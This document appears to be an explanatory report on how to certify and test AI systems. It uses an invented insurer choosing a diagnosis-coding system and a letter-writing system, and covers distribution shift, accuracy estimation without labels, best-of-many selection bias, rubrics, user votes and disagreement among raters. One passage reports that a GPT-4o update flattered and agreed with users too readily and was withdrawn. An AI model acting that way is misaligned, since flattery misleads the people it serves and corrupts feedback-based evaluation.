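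This works because the score of a new record from the same population is equally likely to have any rank among the thousand. It therefore has at least a 95% chance of being among the lowest 950, in which case the right code is on the list. The guarantee holds even if the system's confidence is inaccurate, but the lists get longer and less useful.

The 95% is an average over all records, so it can hide poor results for some of them. If the lists contain the right code for 97% of ordinary records but only 47% of psychiatric ones, which make up 4% of the total, the overall figure is still 95%. The insurer also can't assume that a list with only one code is right 95% of the time. It could calibrate psychiatric records separately if it had enough of them, but that would still give an average over those records rather than a guarantee for one patient.

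The guarantee also averages over all the samples of 999 records that the tester might have drawn. With an unlucky draw, the threshold of 0.88 could produce lists that contain the right code only 94% of the time. To certify the lists from this threshold, the tester would have to check them on a fresh sample and calculate a lower bound, as for any other accuracy figure.

All this depends on exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the old and new records is equally likely. Exchangeability fails when the cases change, for instance because the insurer takes on a hospital group whose doctors use unfamiliar abbreviations. If a fifth of the new records have error scores above 0.88, the lists will contain the right code only 80% of the time. The lists may look no different from before, so the insurer's coders would have to check some of the new records to detect the drop.

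## Why a provider's quality figure may fail in a new domain

In a hypothetical example, another provider offers the insurer a coding system, System E, and reports that it assigns the right code to 90% of records. The provider is honest, and no test questions leaked into the system's training. System E may still do much worse at the insurer, because the provider may have tested it on different tasks, used different settings, or tested several versions and reported the best result.

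### A different mix of tasks

In the provider's test, 80% of the records were routine and 20% were complex. System E coded 95% of the routine records correctly and 70% of the complex ones:

0.80 × 95% + 0.20 × 70% = 90%

At the insurer, only 30% of records are routine and 70% are complex. If System E does as well on each type as it did in the test, the insurer should expect

0.30 × 95% + 0.70 × 70% = 77.5%

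Statisticians call this reweighting. Each routine record in the provider's test counts 0.30/0.80 = 0.375 times, and each complex one 0.70/0.20 = 3.5 times. To find these weights, the insurer only has to sort a sample of its records into the two types, which is much quicker than coding them. But it also needs the provider's accuracy for each type, which it can't work out from the 90% alone.

Reweighting makes the estimate less precise. If the provider tested 1,000 records, the insurer's estimate depends mostly on the 200 complex ones. The standard error rises from 0.9 to 2.3 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 73% to 82%.

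Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, set out when reweighting is valid. One case is covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but the right answer for any given input doesn't. Each test record then gets the weight

p_new(x) / p_old(x)

where p_new(x) and p_old(x) are how common such a record is in the new domain and in the old test. Every kind of record in the new domain must also have appeared in the test. If psychiatric visits make up 10% of the insurer's records and the provider tested none, System E's accuracy on them could be anything, which leaves ten points of doubt about the overall figure.

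With only two types of record, the insurer also has to assume that its complex records are no harder than the provider's. If System E is right on 60% of the insurer's complex records instead of 70%, its overall accuracy on the insurer's records is 70.5%.

Sometimes the frequency of the right answers changes instead. In a flu epidemic, more patients have flu, but a typical flu patient's record looks much the same. This is called label shift, and the weights for it depend on how common each diagnosis is. Garg and colleagues give an example in which the same data fit either kind of shift, but the two sets of weights produce different error rates. The tester therefore has to know from another source which kind of shift occurred.

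Some changes don't appear in the text. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that the usual corrections deal only with changes that a language model can detect from the text. If the right code depends on something the doctor didn't write down, two identical records can need different codes.

### Why unlabeled records don't reveal accuracy

Suppose the insurer takes on a new hospital group and runs 1,000 of the group's records through System E before anyone has coded them. In 200 of them, the doctor wrote little more than "MS, stable, review in six months". "MS" can stand for multiple sclerosis, a disease of the nervous system, or for mitral stenosis, a narrowed heart valve. System E gives all 200 the code for multiple sclerosis, with 98% confidence. It codes 700 of the other 800 correctly.

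| | If "MS" means multiple sclerosis | If "MS" means mitral stenosis |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the records | The same | The same |
| System E's codes and confidence | The same | The same |
| Right codes out of 1,000 | 900 | 700 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 70% |

A formula that uses only the records, the codes and the confidence scores must give the same estimate in both cases. An estimate of 80% would be ten points off either way, and any other estimate would be further off in one of the two cases. The provider's labeled records don't help, because they show only what "MS" meant elsewhere, whereas a coder would find out what it means at this hospital by asking.

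Garg and colleagues prove that knowing everything about the old domain and about the inputs in the new one isn't enough to determine an arbitrary system's accuracy in the new domain. A tester also needs an assumption that determines what the right answers are. Every method of estimating accuracy without labels therefore relies on an assumption about what has changed between the domains, and can fail when that assumption is wrong.

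### How far off the estimates are

Most changes are easier to handle than the "MS" example, so these methods can still be roughly right. Garg and colleagues' method uses the system's confidence. If the system was right on 90% of the old records, the tester finds the confidence level that 90% of those records exceeded. If 81% of the new records exceed the same level, the estimated accuracy is 81%. On the hospital group's records, the method would count System E's confident mistakes about "MS" as correct answers.

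Another approach is to compare several models. When models' accuracy in a new domain follows a straight line against their accuracy in the old one, the rate at which pairs of models agree tends to follow the same line. Measuring agreement requires no right answers, so the tester can fit the line to the agreement rates and use it to estimate new accuracy from old, as *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) explains. But models that have all learned to read "MS" as multiple sclerosis will agree on the wrong code. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) warns that agreement can even rise while the answers are consistently wrong.

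Two newer methods are designed for language models. In *Entropy Sentinel*, Memoli Buffa and Del Corro (2026) recorded how uncertain nine small models were about each next word or word fragment when answering questions from ten mathematics and science benchmarks. They trained a classifier on graded answers from one to four of the benchmarks, then used it to estimate accuracy on the others.

Bottman, Liu and Richardson (2026), in *Operadic consistency*, had models answer each question both directly and in steps. For "Who was First Lady when World War 2 ended?", the steps were to name the President and then his wife. The more often a model's two answers matched, the more accurate it tended to be.

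| Method and test | Typical error of the estimated accuracy |
|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues' confidence method, on image classifiers shown familiar kinds of objects | Mostly under 6 points, but up to about 10 |
| The same method, on kinds of objects missing from the training data | 7 to 18 points |
| Reweighting by confidence, on those same missing kinds | 22 to 32 points |
| Entropy Sentinel, with one graded benchmark | 20 to 27 points |
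| Entropy Sentinel, with four graded benchmarks | 6 to 16 points |
| Operadic consistency, on four sets of multi-step questions | 2 to 5 points |

The last row looks much better than the others, but Bottman and colleagues estimated each model's accuracy using eleven other models' graded answers to the same questions. Grading those answers requires an answer key, which could be used to grade the twelfth model directly.

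In the Entropy Sentinel experiments, the choice of graded benchmarks mattered more than the classifier's design. Training on one easy benchmark and one very hard one reduced the average error to between 3 and 15 points, depending on the model. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro advise retraining the classifier whenever the model's settings change, because a new prompt or answer format can change the model's uncertainty without changing its ability.

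These errors are too large for a certificate. An estimate that is typically six points off can't separate a system at 90% from one at 84%, and the insurer can't know whether its records are among the cases where the method does badly. The estimates are more useful for deciding what to check first. If System E's confidence drops on records from one clinic, the insurer's coders can start there.

### Three products in new domains

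Workado's advertised accuracy of 98.3% was a real test result for academic text, but Workado advertised it to people checking marketing copy and other everyday writing. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, students in Norway had built the underlying model for an undergraduate thesis. They trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, and published test results for academic text, other text and a mixture. The writing that Workado's audience was checking included text from AI models that the students hadn't used in training, and Workado did no tests of its own under those conditions.

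According to the complaint, the other figure in the case, 53%, is the share of AI-written texts that the model caught in non-academic tests (53.2%), although the FTC's announcement called it the accuracy on general-purpose content. The model's best overall accuracy on a mix of human and AI-written non-academic texts was 74.5%. If both figures came from the same test, with equal numbers of each kind, the model must have recognized about 96% of the human-written texts. Its accuracy would then be about 57% for a user whose texts were 90% AI-written and about 91% for a user whose texts were 90% human-written. Neither user could have calculated this from the overall accuracy alone.

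The FTC's *Decision and Order* (2025) records that Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations. Under the proposed settlement, within a day of making any claim about how well its detectors work, Workado would have to post a description of its evidence on its website, according to the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025). A buyer could ask any provider for a similar description.

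The second product is a model from Epic, a medical records company, that warns hospitals when a patient may have sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Researchers usually measure its discrimination, the chance that a patient with sepsis gets a higher score than one without. Random guessing would give 0.5. Epic had reported figures between 0.76 and 0.83. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues tested the model at the University of Michigan's hospitals and found 0.63. At the alert level they examined, it missed 67% of the patients with sepsis while raising alerts in 18% of all hospital stays. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests of this first version ranged from 0.47 to 0.83.

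Epic has since released a second version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports on 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems, where its discrimination ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. That is a clear improvement, but performance still varied a lot between institutions, and many alerts were false. The study recommends that each hospital test the model on its own patients.

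A larger share of alerts can be false even if the model works equally well everywhere. Suppose it catches 80% of sepsis cases and wrongly flags 10% of other patients (invented figures). About 30% of its alerts are right in a hospital where 5% of patients have sepsis, but only about 7% are right where 1% have it. This is another case of label shift, which a discrimination score doesn't reveal.

In the third case, the user changes. *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean, Payne et al., 2025) reports a randomized study that gave 1,298 people in the UK medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Some could consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

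Given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People who consulted the models named one less than 34.5% of the time, no better than the control group. The models alone chose the right kind of care 56.3% of the time on average, while the people using them did so less than 44.2% of the time. Some participants left out important details, and some didn't act on a model's correct suggestion.

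A model that receives a complete case has an easier task than one that receives a worried person's partial account, although these models are old and a newer one might ask better questions. The insurer could have the same problem if its clerks type short summaries into System E, because a test on complete records won't show how accurate the codes will be.

### Different settings

The provider could have tested System E on exactly the right kind of records and still have run it differently. The conditions might compare like this (also invented):

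| Setting | Provider's test | Insurer's use |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning effort | High | Medium |
| Attempts per record | Five, with a majority vote | One |
| Tools | Search of the official coding manual | None |
| Prompt | Refined over several weeks | Written by the insurer's staff |
| Hosting | The provider's own computers | A cheaper cloud service |

Each of these differences could lower the accuracy, and removing them might cost the insurer much more. A majority vote of five attempts means running the system five times on every record. Before comparing prices, the insurer should ask what it would cost to run System E as the provider ran it in the test.

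Reasoning effort can vary even if nobody changes a setting. Artola Velasco and colleagues note that GPT-5, for example, adjusted the depth of its reasoning to each query. Such a system might reason at length about a difficult benchmark question and only briefly about an outpatient record. A contract can require a minimum level of effort, or at least a notice when the level changes.

The same model can give different results when different companies host it. One company may store the model's internal numbers less precisely to save memory, or limit how much text the model can read at once. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the EU), advises testers to record which company hosted the model, along with the reasoning effort, prompts and number of attempts. It also suggests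 a small trial run to check that the results roughly match the developer's published scores. A large gap may mean that the setup is wrong.

The guidance recommends testing under conditions close to those of actual use. It also allows testers to adapt the prompt to each model when they want to measure the most it can do. A provider may therefore honestly publish a figure for System E at its best, while the insurer needs to know how the system will perform in ordinary use.

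Refining a prompt can also inflate the score. If the provider tries many prompts on the test records and keeps the one that works best, that prompt will partly suit the quirks of those records. The International Network calls this one of the most common and serious mistakes in preparing a model for a test. It recommends splitting the questions into three sets: two to five questions for first experiments, roughly 70–80% for refining the setup, and the remaining 20–30% for the reported result.

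The insurer should check how many records those percentages would leave for the final test before copying them. Out of 1,000 coded records, they would leave only 200 to 300, which is too few to certify 90% unless the system is well above it. The guidance says the absolute number of questions usually matters more than the percentage. The insurer could refine its prompt on 100 records and keep 900 for the final test.

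### The best of several results

Suppose the provider has built ten versions of System E, and each is right on exactly 90% of the relevant records. It tests each version on a different random sample of 600. The standard error of each score is about 1.2 points, so some versions will score above 90% and others below it. On average, the highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is 1.54 standard deviations above the mean:

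1.54 × 1.22 ≈ 1.9 points

The highest-scoring version will therefore score about 91.9% on average, although it is no better than the others. The provider can release that version and quote its score without meaning to mislead anyone.

If all ten versions take the same test, an unusually easy set of questions raises all their scores, so the scores differ less than they would on separate tests. With a correlation of 0.75 between the versions' scores, the advantage of picking the best falls to about 0.9 points. If the versions really differ in quality, choosing the highest scorer makes sense, but its score will still tend to be too high. Choosing among several benchmarks, scoring rules or test dates has a similar effect.

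The remedy is to choose the version on one set of records and test it on another. If the provider hasn't done this, it should at least say how many versions it tried. *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2025) describes a research team that claimed a 10.2% relative improvement on the best previous result in a 2015 contest. The team had submitted 200 models to the scoring dataset, more than all the other entrants combined. With 200 equally good models, the best score would on average be about 2.7 standard errors too high.

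*The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 paper by researchers at Cohere and several universities and institutes, made a similar complaint about Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers from unnamed models and the votes determine the models' ranking. The researchers found that a few companies could test many versions privately and then release only the best. They counted 27 private versions from Meta before it released Llama 4. They also estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 models with downloadable weights received less than a third between them. This gave the two companies more data for adapting their models to the voters' tastes.

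The organization behind the site, LMArena, replied that the paper contained factual errors and misleading claims. It said any developer could submit versions for testing before release, and that it published a score only for the model the developer released, so a developer couldn't simply report its highest test score. It also objected to the paper's simulation of the advantage from testing many versions, because real versions differ in quality.

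Picking the best of several different models isn't cheating, as LMArena says, but it biases the published score if that score includes votes cast before the company made its choice. A rating based only on later votes would avoid this bias, though it would still measure the preferences of the site's visitors.

### What a provider must declare under the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle, but it sets no minimum percentage. The provider must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how it measured this. Article 13 also requires the instructions to describe known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect the expected accuracy. For System E, a much larger share of complex records would be an obvious example.

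The Act's rules for most high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. The EU's digital omnibus, a package of amendments, postpones that date to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing risks and setting prices for health insurance. A system that only assigns diagnosis codes may fall outside that list, so the insurer might have to put similar duties in its contract.

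### Checking a sample of local records

Even a carefully qualified figure describes the provider's test. The insurer can check the figure by having senior coders code a random sample of its own recent records, then running System E on the same records with the settings in the contract. This tests the right tasks under the right settings, and if the insurer runs only one test, the result can't be the best of several.

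Suppose System E gets 80 out of 100 right. The 95% interval runs from 71% to 87%, so the insurer can reject the claim that the system is right on 90% of its records. A system with 90% accuracy would get 80 or fewer right in only about one in 500 such tests. The check takes about 33 hours of coders' time, at 20 minutes per record.

This result fits the 77.5% that the insurer calculated by reweighting, and it doesn't mean that the provider's figure was false. If System E got 28 out of 30 routine records in the sample right, and 52 out of 70 complex ones, its accuracy on each type was close to what the provider reported, and the difference in workload would explain most of the gap. If it got only 15 of the 30 routine records right, the insurer should suspect the settings or a local habit, such as an unfamiliar abbreviation.

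A hundred records are enough to detect a large drop in accuracy but not a small one. A check of this size has about a 95% chance of rejecting the 90% figure if the true accuracy is 77.5%, but less than a 25% chance if it is 87%. If System E gets 80 of the 100 records right, the insurer can certify only that its accuracy is at least about 72%, with a 5% chance of error. The insurer needs a larger sample if it wants a certificate, but it can first use the small one to decide whether System E is worth a full test.

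Research supports starting with a small labeled sample from the new domain. *Estimating Large Language Model Capabilities without Labeled Test Data* (2023) cites earlier work in which accuracy on a few such examples was a strong estimate of accuracy on the full test.

The insurer's coders should help design the check, including the definition of a complex record and the rules for acceptable codes. Norman and colleagues learned this from their own project, in which they wrote medical questions from public sources and brought in a physician to supply the diagnoses. They concluded that a test lacks validity if its creators first assemble the data without experts.

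A cheaper option is to have a language model write the test from local documents. Majurski and Matuszek (2025), in *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, split documents into sections and had models write questions and answers about each one. They then compared how models scored on these tests and on questions written by people. The two kinds of test ranked models in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.91. The accuracy figures correlated less closely, at 0.74, and models did slightly better on the generated questions.

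The insurer could use a generated test to narrow a list of ten systems to three. It shouldn't use the test to certify a level of accuracy, because the match in scores is weaker and because answering questions about the coding manual is a different task from coding a doctor's hurried notes.

The local check also goes out of date, so the insurer should repeat it after taking on a new hospital group, and whenever the official codes change or the provider updates the model.

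## Choosing a standard when there is no answer key

The insurer's coders could check System E's codes against the right ones, but the letters that explain refused claims have no answer key. The insurer wants these letters to be accurate, clear and kind, and people disagree about what is kind and how much kindness should count. The score therefore depends on who judges the letters and which qualities they consider.

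Suppose two systems, F and G, each write to a customer about the same refused claim for a knee scan (the systems, the letters and their results are invented). System F writes:

> We have refused your claim for the scan on March 3 because your doctor did not request approval in advance, as clause 7.2 of your policy requires. You may appeal in writing within 180 days of this letter.

System G writes:

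> We're sorry to send you this news while you are coping with a knee injury. Your plan covers a scan only if your doctor asks us first, and that didn't happen. You did nothing wrong. Your doctor can still send us the request, and we will then look at your claim again. You can also appeal.

System F doesn't mention that the doctor can still send the request, which is probably the customer's easiest way to get the money. System G leaves out the appeal deadline.

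### Comparing the output with a person's work

One substitute for an answer key is to ask experts whether they prefer the system's output to a competent person's. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a large benchmark from OpenAI, uses this method for 44 mostly digital occupations from the nine largest sectors of the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their real work into 1,320 tasks, such as preparing a spreadsheet or a slide deck. Each task includes a request, often with reference files, and a professional's finished work. The tasks take an expert seven hours on average.

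For 220 of these tasks, other experts in the same occupation read the request and ranked two or more unlabeled pieces of work. Each model did every task three times, and three experts graded each attempt. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. Ties count in the model's favor, so this is a little further from parity than it sounds. If a model and a professional were equally good and 10% of comparisons were ties, the model would score 55%.

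These scores are from October 2025 and cover models that are now old. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* runs the tasks on current models. In late November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5, Meta's Muse Wonder Full and Kimi K3.1 Pro were almost level at the top. But the benchmark compares models with each other instead of with professionals, so it doesn't update the 47.6%. The first version of GDPval-AA also used a judge model, Gemini 3 Pro, instead of experts, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*.

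The main advantage of expert comparison is that nobody has to define good work in advance. An expert can object to a fault that no list of criteria would have included, and a buyer can easily understand the result. But each comparison took over an hour on average, so nine comparisons on each of 220 tasks could take about 2,000 hours of expert time per model.

The experts also agreed with each other only 71% of the time. If every comparison had a true winner and the experts judged independently, this would mean that each expert was right about 82% of the time. A model that really beat the professional on 20% of tasks would then appear to win about 31%, because experts would mistake more losses for wins than wins for losses. Disagreement between graders can therefore make a weak system look better than it is. When Patwardhan and colleagues gave other experts a sample of the comparisons that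 GPT-5 had lost, those experts preferred GPT-5's work in about 23% of the new ratings.

The same experts rated how bad the losing work was. Most often it was usable but weaker than the professional's, but about 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", with "catastrophic" making up about 3% of all ratings. A win rate counts all these losses equally. An insurer might accept a system that often writes slightly duller letters than its clerks, but not one that occasionally insults a customer.

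For the knee scan, the insurer shows three claims specialists a letter from each system and one from an experienced clerk, who mentioned both the late request and the appeal deadline. All three specialists prefer the clerk's letter to either system's, so this standard doesn't show which system is better.

### Scoring against a rubric

A rubric lists the criteria in advance. The best-known example for AI is HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark of 5,000 health conversations. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), OpenAI developed it with 262 physicians who had practiced in 60 countries and organized it into seven themes. Physicians wrote the criteria. Each criterion has a positive or negative number of points and is marked as met or not met, according to *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025). A response might gain points for advising a patient to call an ambulance and lose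 them for recommending a dangerous dose.

The insurer's rubric for this kind of letter might look like this:

| Criterion | Points | System F | System G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the right reason for the refusal | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| States the appeal deadline | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Explains that the doctor can still request approval | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Names the policy clause | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Acknowledges the customer's situation | 2 | 0 | 2 |
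| States something false | −8 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total out of 16** | | **11 (69%)** | **10 (63%)** |

System F wins by a point. A provider can see from the table why it lost, and two raters can argue about a single line instead of the whole letter. Narrow questions also seem easier to answer consistently. *RubricsTree* (2026) compared two automatic methods of grading AI health advice with the verdicts of six medical experts. Agreement with the experts, corrected for chance, was 0.43 for the method that applied general principles and 0.79 for the one that applied a tree of specific yes-or-no criteria.

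But the ranking depends on the points. If the insurer gave four points instead of two for acknowledging the customer's situation, System G would win by 12 points to 11. *GAPS* (2025) criticizes HealthBench because its physicians weighted the criteria without a transparent rationale or a formal link to the strength of the medical evidence, and proposes generating rubrics from medical guidelines instead. The insurer could similarly take the criteria for the policy clause and the deadline from its own rules, but no rule book specifies how many points to give for acknowledging the customer's situation.

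A total score can also mislead when many of its points come from generic criteria. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, has 2,500 cases with 30 criteria each. Models met 60.2% of the general criteria that recur across cases, such as adding a disclaimer, but only 38.8% of those about a case's specific medical content. Its main score gives no credit to a response that meets fewer than ten of the 30 criteria, a threshold set with physicians' help. GPT-5.2 met 52.1% of all the criteria but got only 32.9% on this stricter score. For the insurer, it would be simpler to make the deadline compulsory, like the blockers in FrontierCode, so that System G's letter would fail however kind it was.

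In April 2026 OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT for clinicians and a harder successor to HealthBench, called HealthBench Professional. The new benchmark covers consultations, documentation and medical research. About a third of its examples come from physicians deliberately looking for weaknesses in the models, and the hardest conversations appear 3.5 times as often as they otherwise would (Becker's Physician Leadership, *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*). GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 in the clinicians' version of ChatGPT and 48.1 outside it, while physicians with unlimited time and web access scored 43.7.

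The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* points out that OpenAI built the test itself, and that it is unclear how much of the 11-point gain comes from the clinical setup and how much from the benchmark's design. The physicians' low score also shows how far a rubric can be from what competent people write. The physicians may have lost points for omitting things the rubric rewards, not for giving bad advice. The benchmark deducts points for length because a long response can collect points by mentioning everything.

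### Counting users' votes

The insurer could instead ask the people who receive the letters. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks AI models this way, by turning its visitors' votes between pairs of answers into ratings similar to the Elo ratings of chess players. If models A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the formula predicts that A's share of the votes between them will be

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

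Two models with the same rating should each get half the votes. In the original chess system, the winner of each game takes points from the loser, and takes more if the result was unexpected. If the maximum is 20 points, a win against an equal opponent earns 10, and a win against one rated 200 points higher earns about 15. A site with many votes can instead calculate all the ratings together by finding the set that best fits the results.

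A small difference in ratings predicts a nearly even split of votes. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives Arena ratings for March 2026 of 1,503 for Anthropic's best model, 1,495 for xAI's, 1,494 for Google's and 1,481 for OpenAI's. By the formula, Anthropic's model would get about 53% of the votes against OpenAI's. GDPval-AA uses the same kind of rating, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 1,866 and the reference model, a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at 1,600, so Claude would be expected to win about 82% of their comparisons. Neither percentage shows whether the work is good enough to use, because the predictions depend only on the differences between ratings and would stay the same if every rating rose by 100 points.

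Votes are easy to collect, and they can capture qualities that no one managed to put in a rubric. But voters also favor things that a buyer may not want. In August 2024, Chatbot Arena began adjusting its ratings for answer length and for formatting such as headings and lists. Length had the largest effect. After the adjustment, GPT-4o mini fell in the ranking and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. The change shows that votes partly measured style, although the adjustment may also remove some real quality, since length and formatting can make an answer better.

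Style can sway experts too. In the GDPval study, a prompt that told GPT-5 to check its files for errors and bad formatting raised its win rate by five percentage points. Many of the problems it fixed were visual, such as black squares that had appeared in more than half of its PDFs. Claude did especially well on appearance and GPT-5 on accuracy, so the winner depended partly on how much each expert cared about layout. Style can also reveal which model produced the work. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, and Grok sometimes gave its own name.

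Flattery can also win approval. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that praised and agreed with users too readily. The company said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that such feedback can favor agreeable answers. Although those ratings were not votes between two models, a voter who enjoys flattery has the same reason to choose the more flattering answer.

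When the insurer shows the knee-scan letters to 100 customers, 64 prefer System G's (this figure is also invented). The specialists considered both letters worse than the clerk's, and System F's letter scored higher than System G's on the rubric. The customers may well be right about which letter is kinder, but they haven't read the policy, so they can't notice that a deadline is missing.

It is more useful to test what customers understood than to ask for their votes. After reading a letter, each customer answers two questions, one about why the insurer refused the claim and one about what they can do about it and by when. These questions have right answers, so this part of clarity becomes a verifiable task. Customers who read System G's letter would fail the part about the deadline, and the insurer would learn more from that than it did from their votes.

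### Why qualified raters disagree

All three standards rely on people, and even well-qualified people give different verdicts. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analyzed 60,896 physician verdicts on whether a response met a criterion. Usually two physicians judged each case, and they disagreed 22.5% of the time. That rate is high given that they marked about 77% of the criteria as met, since two people who did so at random would disagree only about 35% of the time.

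Little of the disagreement came from a few unusually strict or lenient physicians. The physician's identity explained just 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and removing the votes of seven outliers lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. Missing context and ambiguous wording in the conversation more than doubled the odds that physicians would disagree. Surprisingly, real medical uncertainty made no detectable difference. Better information should therefore reduce disagreement, but not by much, because these gaps explained only about 3% of the variation in it.

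For the insurer, it is useful to separate mistakes from legitimate differences. If a specialist accepts a letter that gives customers 90 days to appeal when the policy allows 180, that is a mistake, and anybody with the claim file can correct it. If one specialist finds "You did nothing wrong" reassuring and another finds it patronizing, neither has made a mistake. The insurer could separate the two in this way:

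1. Give every rater the claim file and the same written rubric.
2. Have each rater grade alone and give a short reason for every rejection.
3. Slip a few letters in twice. A rater who changes a verdict without noticing is inconsistent.
4. Check the factual reasons against the file and correct verdicts that rest on a mistake.
5. Keep the disagreements that remain and report how many there are.

The last step differs from the procedure for diagnosis codes. Two coders who disagree should discuss the record, because it usually has one right code. If the specialists discussed the tone of a letter until they agreed, the most confident one might win, and the score would hide a disagreement that also exists among customers.

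A single rater may also consider more than one verdict reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when raters must choose only one. Suppose two panels of ten specialists have to say whether the tone of System G's letter is acceptable, and six in each panel say yes. In the first panel, the four who say no would have preferred a more formal letter but also consider "yes" reasonable. In the second, the four think the tone is plainly wrong. Both panels split six to four, but all ten specialists can accept the letter in the first and only six can in the second. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices can't distinguish such cases, however many ratings the tester collects.

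Their experiments compared ways to choose a judge model to replace human raters. They used nine commercial models and 11 rating tasks, such as whether a text was toxic or a summary fitted its source. The usual method, which picks the model that best matches people's forced choices, selected models that performed up to 31% worse than those selected by a method that allows several defensible ratings. The human data contained only forced choices, so the researchers had to simulate which other answers people would have accepted. The typical loss depends on how often real raters are torn between answers.

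The simplest remedy is to add an option such as "either answer is defensible" and tell raters when to use it. If the insurer already has many yes-or-no verdicts, it can have a small share of those letters rated both ways and use the results to adjust the rest. In the experiments, 100 items rated both ways worked almost as well as complete data. The insurer still has to decide how to count the borderline letters. It might pass a letter if the doubt is about tone but fail it if the doubt is about whether the customer could miss a deadline.

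### Writing the certificate

A certificate for the letters can still have the five parts of the one for diagnosis codes, but it also needs to name the judges and show how well they agreed (all figures invented):

> **Population:** letters explaining why the insurer refused outpatient claims it received in 2025.  
> **System:** System F, version 2.0, with one draft per claim and no human editing.  
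> **Panel:** three claims specialists chosen by the insurer, each with at least five years' experience, who graded separately without knowing who wrote the letters.  
> **Scoring rule:** a letter passes if it has no factual errors, states the appeal deadline, and is acceptable to at least two of the three specialists under the attached rubric.  
> **Level:** at least 89% of letters are acceptable to this panel under this rubric. (The tester drew 400 claims at random, and 368 letters passed.)  
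> **Agreement:** all three specialists gave the same verdict on 324 of the 400 letters (81%).  
> **Chance of error:** at most 5%.

The agreement figure has to come from System F's own letters, because agreement can depend on the system. In *ClinConsensus*, two groups of physicians graded the same responses from 11 models. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.84 for DeepSeek V3.2's responses and 0.71 for Kimi K2.5's. They often disagreed about plausible responses that left something important implicit, such as when to seek emergency care.

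The voting rule matters just as much. Of the 368 letters that passed, all three specialists accepted 310 and only two accepted the other 58. If the rule had required all three to accept, the pass rate would have been 77.5% instead of 92%. The insurer should set the rule before anyone grades a letter, for the same reason it sets the threshold for diagnosis codes in advance.

The 5% covers the chance that the 400 claims were unusually easy to write about, but not the chance that the three specialists were unusually lenient. To claim that the letters are acceptable to claims specialists in general, the insurer would need to draw many specialists from a wider group and include the differences between them in the margin of error. Three specialists are too few to estimate those differences well.

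Some people would see nothing strange in a certificate based on judgment. Examiners mark essays by written criteria, and medical schools have examiners watch students treat actors who play patients. Students qualify based on these judgments. Medicine also relies on opinions about which experts sometimes disagree. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists' agreement was 75.3% on breast biopsies overall and 48% on borderline cases of abnormal cells. Hospitals still act on biopsy reports, so it would be odd to demand more agreement about a letter.

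Others object to the word "certificate". *ClinConsensus* describes itself as a diagnostic benchmark "rather than a pass/fail certificate" and warns that a high-scoring response may still leave out something important for the patient. It recommends using the benchmark only as one part of a broader safety evaluation that includes expert review. Readers may also forget the qualifications attached to a score. Reuel (2025), in *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?*, gives the example of an 87% score on GPQA, which developers present as evidence of "graduate-level reasoning", although the test consists of 448 multiple-choice questions in three sciences. "89% acceptable to this panel under this rubric" could just as easily become "89% of letters are good" in a brochure.

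The comparison with examinations is only fair if the provider, like a student, doesn't choose the examiner. Otherwise, it could try several panels and publish the verdict of the most generous one. The certificate is therefore much more credible if the insurer or an outside tester chooses the specialists and writes the rubric. If a specialist later leaves, the replacement should regrade some of the old letters before judging new ones, because a change in the score could otherwise come from the new specialist instead of the system.

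## Measuring the errors of an AI judge

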